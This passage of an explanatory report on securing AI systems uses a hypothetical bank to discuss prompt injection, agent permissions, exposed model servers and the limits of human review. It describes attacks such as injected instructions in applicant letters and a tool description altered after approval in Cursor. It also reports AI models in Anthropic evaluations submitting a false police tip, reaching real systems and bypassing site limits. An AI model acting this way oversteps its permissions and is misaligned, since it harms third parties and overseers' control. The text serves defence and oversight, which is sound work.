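The argument is persuasive about models, though David C says only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. It doesn't show that every system built on a model is insecure, because ordinary software around the model can rule out a particular leak, for example by giving the assistant no way to send anything.

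Most individual attacks fail. In two public competitions that Damianakis and Psounis drew on, only about 2% of distinct attempts succeeded. But an attacker can keep trying. If each of 100 letters had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. A model that ignores one letter will probably ignore a near copy of it, but attackers also learn from their failures.

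David C's advice to the people responsible for these systems covers awareness, design, resistance and monitoring:

- Developers, security staff and whoever owns the risk should know that prompt injection exists and that no product removes it completely.
- Ordinary software, and not the model, should limit what the system can do. The designers should ask what would happen if an attacker could use its tools directly.
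- Marking outside text as data is worthwhile. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and buyers should be wary of any product that claims to "stop" the attack.
- The operator should log enough to notice an attack, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Failed attempts to use a tool deserve attention, because an attacker will probably need several tries.

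If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

David C also cites a design rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An applicant cannot read other applicants' payslips, so an assistant reading an applicant's letter shouldn't be able to either.

The rule would have prevented the leak, but following it strictly would also have stopped the assistant from comparing the letter with the bank's fraud records, because an applicant can't see those records. The bank could restore part of this check by having the assistant extract only the stated income and start date, as a number and a date, and having an ordinary program make the comparison. Values in those formats can't carry an instruction, although they could still be false.

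How much of this an operator needs depends on who supplies the text. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000, so an agent that reads random web pages would rarely meet one. They also cite a Google measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Loan applicants have a much better reason to plant injections than most people who publish web pages, so the bank should expect a higher rate in its own mail.

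### What companies write in their standing instructions

The quickest response is to add a sentence to the assistant's standing instructions telling it to ignore commands in letters. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, September 2026) examines how companies use standing instructions, based on 407 sets from 62 companies. Other people had extracted most of these sets from products and posted them online.

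The texts were mostly about operating the product. A simple program sorted their paragraphs by purpose and assigned 58% of the words to tools and procedures, about 5% to safety policy and 0.2% to separating instructions from outside material. The strictest rules, those with words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", included 639 lines about using tools and 56 about harmful content.

The researchers looked for five techniques against prompt injection in a smaller set of texts covering all 62 companies. They found at least one at 35 companies, most of which relied only on telling the model not to reveal its instructions. Seven companies combined three or more. Keeping instructions secret is a weak defence, as the existence of the collection suggests. It also wouldn't have protected the payslips, because the applicant's letter works whether or not the applicant knows the bank's instructions.

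These figures don't show that companies neglect security. A company may have put its limits in ordinary software, as David C recommends, where they wouldn't appear in the leaked texts. One sentence on security can also matter more than a thousand words on formatting. Nobody can confirm that the texts are complete or genuine, and when the researchers checked 48 of the program's decisions, 73% were right.

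A comparison of five Anthropic models found that the instructions Anthropic published averaged about 3,100 words, with roughly a third on safety. The leaked versions averaged about 20,200 words, with 9% on safety and 57% on tools. A customer who read only the published text would miss most of the material on what the system can do.

Patsakis and colleagues recommend recording each version of standing instructions and testing them after every change, as developers do with software. One text in their collection ran to 34,900 words and named 15 different models, and any of those references could go out of date. They found 85 texts with instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These instructions may apply to different situations, but somebody has to check whether they do. At the bank, a version record would also show who told the assistant to describe a broker's payslips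 as verified.

### What an agent may do unasked

An agent is more useful if it can work without stopping for approval, so operators give it standing permission for some actions. Other actions need a person's approval, which is a safeguard only if that person reads the request.

A mistake that does little harm once can do a lot of harm when an agent repeats it. If an agent takes 20,000 actions a month and one in 1,000 is wrong, it makes 20 mistakes a month. The loan officer can delete a bad draft, but he can't recall a payslip that has gone to a stranger. It makes sense to let the assistant write drafts without being asked, but to forbid it from deleting files or contacting new addresses.

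Permissions can also remain in force after the thing that was approved has changed. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software. The model learns how to use each tool by reading a description that comes with it. An attacker can offer a harmless tool, wait for people to approve it and then change the description or the code. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* describes a case in the code editor Cursor, where an attacker could alter a tool's configuration after a user had approved it once, and so run commands without a new approval. Cursor's makers have since released fixes. It is safer to tie each approval to one exact version of a tool and to require a new approval when anything changes.

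Two companies can buy similar agents and get quite different permissions by default. In the same comparison of seven tools, Claude Desktop rarely acted without explicit confirmation, while Cline and Continue let users choose which actions to approve automatically. The researchers rated Cline's risk as high and Claude Desktop's as low to medium. These ratings are judgements based on published reports, and the products change every few weeks, so the specific differences matter less now than the fact that defaults vary.

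### Live internet access in Anthropic's tests

AI developers make the same decision when they test their own models. Anthropic let models use the live internet in some internal evaluations. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July 2026, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

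No attacker was involved in the false tip. The people who designed the test had let the model submit forms on real websites chosen at random. Read-only access would have prevented the tip but made the test less realistic, and realism is presumably why testers want live access.

The police learned of the false tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, including the time Anthropic took to find it and any time it took to report it. The delay did little damage in this case because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. A plausible tip about a recent crime could have wasted detectives' time for weeks before anyone knew it was false.

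Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, some of which involved US government websites. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the problems in a review that began in July, and that the suspension will last until the company is confident it can monitor and control its agents.

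Suspension is a sensible response, though it came late. Anthropic allowed the access before it could reliably see how its models used it, and a company with less expertise would probably do no better. The bank could instead give an agent access to a few approved websites, read its logs for a month and only then add more sites.

Sometimes a model gets access that nobody chose to give it. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Each side may have thought the other had closed the connection.

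*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic has since built to detect models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This should help with wrongly configured tests, but probably less with a test like the one in Philadelphia, where the access was intended but misused.

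### Servers that anyone can reach

Those tests let models reach out to the internet. An operator can also make the opposite mistake and let the internet reach in.

A company that runs a model on its own computer needs a program that passes requests to the model. By default, such programs often accept requests only from the same computer. When a colleague wants to use the model from another computer, the operator changes one setting, and the program accepts requests from any address. If the program doesn't require a password and no firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can use the model.

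Keeping the server's address private doesn't help much. The older and still common type of internet address has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a scanner that tries a million a second can try them all in about 72 minutes. A stranger who finds the server can use the company's computing power, send enough queries to imitate the model, or read any files that the model's tools can open.

In January 2026 SentinelOne and Censys, two companies that sell security products and data, reported about 175,000 publicly reachable copies of Ollama in 130 countries. Ollama is a popular program for running AI models on one's own computer. The companies collected the data over 293 days, so fewer copies were open on any one day, and a computer whose address changed may have been counted more than once. By default, Ollama accepts only requests from the computer it runs on, so many of the people running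 these copies had either changed that safe setting or used an installation package that changed it for them.

Servers other than the one running the model can also expose users' data. In January 2025 Wiz, which also found Microsoft's storage link, discovered that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch.

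This case complicates the NCSC's advice on monitoring. If the bank logs everything its assistant reads, the log will contain every applicant's letters and payslips and be as valuable to a thief as the loan files. The operator should restrict who can read the log and delete old entries. Somebody should also scan the bank's own addresses from outside every week, since the person who opened a server for a colleague may not remember doing it.

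### What users paste into chatbots

The loan officer can bypass all these settings by copying and pasting. Suppose an applicant sends a letter in Polish, and the bank's assistant handles only English. The officer pastes the letter into a free chatbot through his personal account and gets a good translation in seconds.

The letter is now in an account that the bank doesn't control. The chatbot's provider may keep it and, depending on the account's settings, may use it to train later models. The bank can't see what he pasted, delete it or close the account when he leaves his job. If a data scientist pastes code that contains a password, anyone who later sees that conversation can use the password. The bank can make a leaked password useless by changing it once it learns of the leak, but it has no similar fix for an applicant's salary or medical history.

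Employers often blame this on carelessness, but the loan officer might say that he needed to read a letter and had no approved way to do it.

Surveys show that using AI against company policy is common, but not why people do it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. The answers are self-reported, and KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, worked with the university on the study.

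Carelessness is a less complete explanation given the 40% figure. Some of these employees were probably breaking general rules on confidential data that nobody had applied to chatbots. But even an employee who knows the rules may have no permitted tool for translating the letter.

Providing an approved tool doesn't always keep data out of public ones either. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were not classified, but they were marked for official use only, and the uploads set off automatic security warnings. CISA's parent department had its own chatbot, which kept data on federal networks, and blocked ChatGPT for most staff, but the official had obtained special permission to use ChatGPT. CISA said the use was short and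 limited, and that controls were in place.

The exception may help explain this case, because people can easily mistake permission to use a tool for permission to use it with any document. Neither a missing tool nor general ignorance of security can explain it. One senior official's behavior is weak evidence about loan officers, who rarely get exceptions.

The bank could test which explanation fits its own staff. Suppose 60 of its 100 loan officers admit, in an anonymous survey, to using personal chatbots for work. For three months, the bank gives half of its branches an approved assistant that handles translation and changes nothing at the others. If use of personal chatbots falls from 60% to 15% in the first group and stays the same in the second, most of these people were using them because they lacked an approved tool. If use barely changes in either group, the lack of a tool was not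 the main reason, and the bank should look at habit or at how well staff understand the rules.

The first result seems more likely, because people often avoid safeguards that slow their work, as developers seemed to do with limits on coding agents. People would probably avoid an approved assistant for the same reason if it were slower than the free one or refused half the documents.

Blocking public chatbots without offering an alternative can lead staff to use them outside the bank's network. The loan officer can photograph the letter with his phone and upload the picture, and the bank's network will have no record that the letter left. Before blocking anything, the bank would do better to ask staff which tasks they use these tools for, and to promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering.

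## Human review of model outputs

An approved assistant with sensible permissions will still produce some bad outputs, and the bank relies on its staff to notice them. In human review, a person checks a model's output or proposed action before or after it takes effect. Companies and lawmakers often treat this review as the last safeguard. It works well on some faults and hardly at all on others, and how well it works depends heavily on how many outputs each person has to check.

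### Before the action, after it, or only a sample

In review before action, nothing happens until a person approves it. The loan officer reads the score and the summary, then grants or refuses the loan. This can prevent harm altogether, but every case has to wait for a reviewer. This kind of review makes most sense for actions the bank can't undo, such as sending an applicant's payslips to a new address.

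In review after action, the system acts first and a person checks later. The assistant might sort incoming documents into folders immediately, and a clerk might move the misplaced ones the next morning. This is fine for mistakes the bank can reverse.

In a spot check, people review a sample of the outputs, either before or after they take effect. This takes little work and gives an estimate of how often a system goes wrong, but it can't stop faults in outputs that nobody checked.

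The same choices arise when colleagues approve each other's changes, but models produce far more to check. The bank's staff make 20 sensitive changes a week, while its assistant might write 1,000 summaries a day.

### What a reviewer needs

Review works only under certain conditions:

- **A visible fault.** Something in front of the reviewer has to differ from what a correct output would look like.
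- **Skill.** The loan officer can spot an implausible salary, but probably not a security flaw in a program.
- **Time.** Reading a six-page letter takes several minutes, and an officer with 30 seconds will read only the summary.
- **Independent evidence.** The officer needs the payslip itself. Rereading the assistant's summary of it only shows whether the summary is consistent.
- **Power to refuse.** If a manager questions every refusal and never questions an approval, the officer will soon stop refusing.

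If any one of these is missing, the others can be useless. For example, an officer with the skill and time to check a stated income still can't do so without seeing the payslip.

### Outputs that look right

A person can judge many outputs by comparing them with something else. If a summary gives an income of £3,000 a month but the payslip shows £2,000, anyone who reads both will see the mistake.

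A decision from a backdoored model is much harder to judge. When someone applies with the invented job title that the backdoor favours, the loan officer sees a 93% chance of repayment, similar to the scores of hundreds of honest applicants. He can confirm that the form is complete and the income is real, but even with more time he couldn't work out from one application what the score should have been. An explanation might not help either, because it could accurately list a steady job and low debts when the real reason for the score was the job title.

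To catch this, the bank needs checks that compare many decisions, such as the ones Hall suggested. An analyst can run those, but an officer reading one file at a time can't.

Computer code is somewhere between easy and hard to review. A program may do everything the customer asked and also let any user open another user's records. Nobody will notice this in normal use, but a reviewer who knows to log in as one user and try to open another's records will find it in a minute.

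### One reviewer and 1,000 summaries

Suppose 20 of the assistant's 1,000 daily summaries are harmful, meaning they would lead to a wrong loan decision. Suppose also that a person could spot each of them by reading the applicant's documents. The bank's only reviewer has 400 minutes a day to check summaries, so she could check 200 for two minutes each or all 1,000 for 24 seconds each.

| What she checks | Harmful summaries she sees | Share of those she catches | Caught per day |
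|---|---|---|---|
| A random 200 | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| All 1,000, in haste | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| The riskiest 200, if they hold 80% of the harm | 16 | 70% | 11.2 |

Checking the riskiest 200 looks best, but about nine harmful summaries still get through every day. Each row also depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong.

The random sample gives an accurate estimate only if the bank knows that the reviewer catches 70% of the harmful summaries she reads. Otherwise, the bank will see an average of 2.8 harmful summaries in 200 and conclude that 1.4% are harmful, or 14 a day instead of 20. The number she catches also varies a lot from day to day. On about one day in 20 she would catch none (0.86²⁰ is roughly 5%), and a manager might wrongly take that as a sign that fewer summaries were harmful.

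Checking everything depends on the reviewer being as alert at five o'clock as she was at nine. The 40% figure also doesn't account for false alarms. If she wrongly flags 5% of the 980 good summaries, she raises 49 false alarms a day. Only 8 of her 57 flags are then correct, and somebody has to look at the rest.

Checking the riskiest summaries works only if the bank can tell which ones they are. If the 200 summaries ranked riskiest held only 57% of the harm, a reviewer who checked them would do no better than by rushing through everything, and at 20% she would do no better than by checking a random sample. People can also exploit the ranking. If applicants learn that loans under £5,000 rarely get a second look, the dishonest ones will ask for £4,900. If the bank ranks cases by the model's uncertainty, a backdoored approval will be among the last that anyone checks.

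Every harmful summary counts as equally bad in all three rows, although one may cost the bank £500 and another £50,000. Ranking by expected loss would be better than ranking by the chance of an error.

As a reasonable compromise, the reviewer could spend most of each day on the riskiest summaries and check 20 others chosen at random. Over 20 working days, she would check 400 summaries the bank had considered safe. About two of those should be harmful if the ranking works as assumed, so if she finds ten, the bank will know its ranking is poor.

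### Why people agree with machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error it can cause. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it. The loan officer makes an omission error if he overlooks a large debt that the assistant left out, and a commission error if he refuses an honest applicant because the assistant called a genuine payslip suspicious.

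The best-known experiment was published in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Students in a simulated flying task watched reliable gauges and responded to events. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention certain events, the students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

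The participants were students in a laboratory who had nothing to lose by being wrong. But Green cites similar behaviour among police in London, who judged a live facial-recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were.

Agreeing with a machine is often sensible. If the assistant is right 98% of the time and an officer working alone is right 95% of the time, an officer who always agrees will make fewer mistakes than one who ignores it. But the 2% of outputs that are wrong may include nearly all those that an attacker has influenced, so habits that work well for ordinary errors can leave an officer badly prepared for an attack.

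### Why people miss rare faults

People also tend to miss things that they seldom see. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, a task that resembles checking luggage at an airport. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. The tools were no harder to see, but the volunteers gave up searching sooner after many pictures without one.

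Part of this effect may come from hasty answers. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that misses fell sharply when people could correct their previous answer, because people had often noticed the target just after pressing "no". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tried the same remedy in 2009 with more realistic luggage images, and people still often missed rare targets. So an "undo" button is worth having but probably isn't enough to solve the problem.

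Only 2% of the bank's summaries are harmful, so its reviewer would probably do worse on real work than in a test where half the summaries were harmful. Sending her the riskiest 200 also helps with this, since 8% of those are harmful.

The bank could also plant faults in her work, as it might with the people who approve staff changes. If it planted 20 a day, she would meet faults more often and the bank could measure how many she catches. If she caught 14 of the 20 on one day, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 90%. If she caught 140 of 200 over ten days, the range would narrow to about 64–76%. Planted faults only test her on the kinds of fault that the bank thought of, so a good result is weak evidence that she would catch a backdoor.

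### How often people approve an agent's requests

Coding agents provide unusually good data on human review because their makers can count what people approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has normally asked users for approval before running many commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people who have to click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. The share was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

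Reviewers can have a high approval rate even if they check every request carefully. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had to show them a request they should refuse.

Researchers hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

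The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer handling a company's real data, since they were paid to finish a task on a machine that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also published the result to justify a new default called auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for people at work. But the fall during a session is harder to attribute to the testers' incentives, which were the same at the end as at the beginning.

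The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. Based on their overall refusal rate, they would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. A tired person reviewing what the automatic check let through therefore added very little. In a test of an earlier version, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user asked for.

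Some people avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance.

The same users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of the proposals in which Claude described what it intended to do and asked for approval. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger. Still, people evidently read plans, perhaps because plans come up less often, are written in ordinary language and concern something the user cares about. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that as users gain experience, they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

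The bank should therefore have its assistant ask for approval rarely. If the assistant asks before opening every attachment, the loan officer will soon approve requests without reading them. But if it asks only before contacting a new address or changing a customer's record, he might see three requests a day and read them all. Anthropic similarly still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

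### Security staff who expect to stop checking

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. All of them had used language models. Most liked the models for summaries and reports but did not trust them to decide whether an alert was a real attack.

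The researchers asked interviewees to rate five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance, leaked data, and over-reliance. Over-reliance was rated the worst in almost every interview. One manager explained that staff find that a model works at home, then find that it works in the office too, and "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier". If nothing goes wrong, they skip it again. A few of the 25 interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output themselves.

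The participants blamed over-reliance on time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and fluent explanations that make wrong answers look right. Some also thought that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. These are opinions, and the researchers had included over-reliance in the list that everyone rated. But the participants check alerts for a living and were describing their own colleagues, so their opinions deserve some weight.

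Many people proposed that models give reasons and sources so that staff could verify their answers. Others replied that the sources can be unreliable and that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong conclusion. An explanation helps if it shows the reviewer where to look, for example by identifying the log line that triggered an alert. If it only makes the answer more persuasive, it can make automation bias worse.

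A majority also thought that models should err on the side of raising false alarms and let people sort them out. That is reasonable when a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted hour, but false alarms take up reviewers' limited time. Suppose a team can properly examine 100 alerts a day, and its model raises 80 that include 8 of the day's 10 attacks. At a more cautious setting, the model raises 400 alerts that include all 10. If the team picks 100 of the 400 at random, it will see only 2.5 attacks on average. The cautious setting is better only if the team can hire more people or rank the alerts well.

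Several people described requiring two reviewers to approve a new procedure before anyone uses it. That probably works better than checking every alert twice, because a team writes few procedures and applies each one many times.

Some of the 25 argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others said that models are most useful to junior staff. If both are right, the people who use the models most are the least able to review their outputs. One analyst worried that a generation of staff who rely on models will never learn to work without them.

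### Flaws in code that an AI wrote

Researchers have studied programmers more than any other group of reviewers, beginning with assistants that are now very old. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people several security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. According to the summary in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), people with the assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests wrote safer code.

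Perry and colleagues' study became famous, but not all research at the time agreed with it. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, point out that Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference between programmers with and without an assistant. Sandoval and colleagues' task involved low-level C code, so the two results may both be right about different kinds of work. Neither can show how people do with the agents of 2026. Perry and colleagues' finding of false confidence is the most likely to last, because it concerns people rather than a particular model.

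Morkonda and colleagues tested seven assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, and found that all of them wrote code with vulnerabilities, most of critical or high severity. Those models are now outdated. The 81 requests they gave the assistants came from a collection designed to produce common weaknesses, so the results don't show how often the assistants' code was unsafe in ordinary use.

Andročec tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, by having it write six web applications, such as a shop and a file-upload service, from descriptions that didn't mention security. It then wrote all six again from the same descriptions plus a standard list of security requirements. He checked the 12 applications with automatic tools and by hand. The first six had 51 confirmed flaws, including 2 critical and 11 of high severity. The second six had 24, none critical or of high severity.

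A paragraph of requirements removed the worst flaws before anyone had to review the code. This resembles Naiakshina and colleagues' older finding that students wrote more secure code when the task asked for it. The experiment was small, though. The model wrote each version once, and one person judged all the flaws. Andročec also cites a 2025 benchmark called SusVibes, in which an agent produced working solutions for 61% of 200 tasks but secure ones for only 10.5%. Hints about the likely vulnerability hardly helped. SusVibes tested older models, and its tasks came from real software projects, which may be harder to secure than a small new application.

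The way a person describes a programming task can affect the security of the code a model writes, even when the request doesn't mention security. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote four versions of requests for 165 programming tasks, ranging from an expert's precise specification to a beginner's vague one. The vaguer the request, the more often the models wrote insecure code, because they had to fill in what the user had left out and sometimes did so unsafely. Asking a model to check and correct its own code reduced the problem.

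In Andročec's study, only manual testing found the most serious flaw. The automatic tools could detect a dangerous pattern in the code or a missing setting on a running site, but they had no information about what the application was supposed to allow. A person who understands a shop knows that customers shouldn't be able to set their own prices, and can test whether the site lets them. Manual testing here meant running planned checks for a list of suspected flaws, so someone who had only read through the code and approved it might well have missed this one.

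### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Even skilled reviewers can fall behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is added.

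The company reached the goal after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of the changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of changes | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

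These percentages understate the reviewers' effort. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, people commented on about 39 and left 11 without any human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every earlier 100. People did more careful work in total, commenting on about 65 of them, but they left 99 unreviewed, about nine times as many as before.

The decline came from the volume of work, not from people reviewing AI-written changes less strictly. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance.

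Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. For ordinary bugs, which break something and lead somebody to reverse the change, this may mean that much of the old human review had achieved little, or that AI reviewers replaced it successfully. But a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, until an attacker finds it. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects and incidents, so the result is reassuring about crashes but provides very little evidence about security.

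The company was also an unusually keen user of AI and set no limit on its developers' spending on the tools. The change seems to have been milder in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines GitHub projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the change's author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and that share stayed roughly level. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

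That gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people whose work gets little review account for most of it. The review rate was lowest for "fleet operators", who appear to be people directing many agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. These contributors already got less review than others, and agents seem to have let them produce much more.

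A company could respond by limiting how many unreviewed changes one person may add, or by deciding in advance which changes need a human reader. He and colleagues recommend the second. At the bank, a new colour for a button could go in after an automatic check, while anything that affects loan records, passwords or the approval threshold would wait for a person to review it. Their data also suggest that it is useful to track the share of reviews with comments. Approvals without comments stayed at about half of all changes at the company they studied, so a manager who checked only whether a person had clicked "approve" would have missed much of the decline.

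### Whether a required check gives false assurance

Green thinks many rules requiring human review do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and 7 called for human involvement to be "meaningful".

His argument goes roughly like this:

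1. These rules let an agency use a risky algorithm on the condition that a person oversees its decisions.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.
3. The condition therefore permits the algorithm without providing the protection that was meant to justify it.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who approved the decision.

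Green argues that letting people overrule the algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because they often overrule it in the wrong cases. He cites American judges who frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and who were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

The bank can make the same mistake. Suppose a filter stops 180 of 200 harmful summaries a day, leaving the 20 in the earlier calculation. The reviewer catches 11 of those, so 9 get through. A manager then switches off the filter to save money, because "a person checks them anyway". If the riskiest 200 summaries still include 80% of the harmful ones, the reviewer sees 160 harmful summaries and catches 112, so 88 of the 200 get through. The filter alone would have let through only 20. The reviewer is doing excellent work by any ordinary standard, but the bank is worse off because it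 relied on her to do too much.

The usual reply is that human review fails when it is badly designed but otherwise helps, and there is decent evidence for this. Green himself notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Users of Claude Code rejected plenty of plans, and the worst flaw in Andročec's study appeared only in manual tests. In each case, the reviewer had something specific to examine and knew enough to disagree.

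The reply and the objection are largely compatible. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and to get public approval for both before it starts. Someone who believes in well-designed review should be glad to provide that evidence. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when there is no such evidence. Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision, while many of the policies he criticises would allow it as long as a person oversees it.

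Green is more persuasive here, at least where mistakes are serious. A regulator can easily confirm that a person is reviewing outputs, but learns almost nothing from this about how many faults that person catches. Later evidence from coding agents suggests the problem is worse than Green could have known. However, his sources mostly concern courts, police and welfare offices. A bank that can plant known faults and count how many its reviewers catch is in a better position than a judge, who may never find out which decisions were wrong.

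Measuring human oversight is still an unsolved problem for regulators. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can check that a bank's policy names a reviewer, but to learn whether the reviewer is effective, the inspector would have to see her results on outputs whose faults are already known.

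### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains such a requirement for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in employment, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

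- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The article doesn't generally require a person to check every output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

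Organisations that use high-risk systems have a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

The two articles together cover skill and the power to refuse fairly well. "Support" could include time, but neither article limits how many cases one person may handle. The law requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify what share of faults reviewers must catch. Independent evidence isn't listed either, although an officer who sees only the assistant's summary could hardly monitor it for faults.

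The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part. Making people aware is easy, but in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security incidents with agents were no less likely to approve requests carelessly. If a bank shows its officers a slide about automation bias and then gives them 30 seconds per file, it may be able to claim that they were aware of the bias, but they would still miss most of what they missed before.

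None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses, so a lender like the bank would have until December 2027. The same law softened Article 4's duty on AI literacy. Companies must now support their staff in developing sufficient AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that staff achieve it.

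Some of the people affected don't know the rules. One European analyst told Thurner and colleagues that there were no regulations on using language models in security work "at all", while another European practitioner called the legal restrictions "showstoppers". The bank could use the extra year to measure how many planted faults its reviewer catches at 50, 100 and 200 summaries a day, and hire accordingly.
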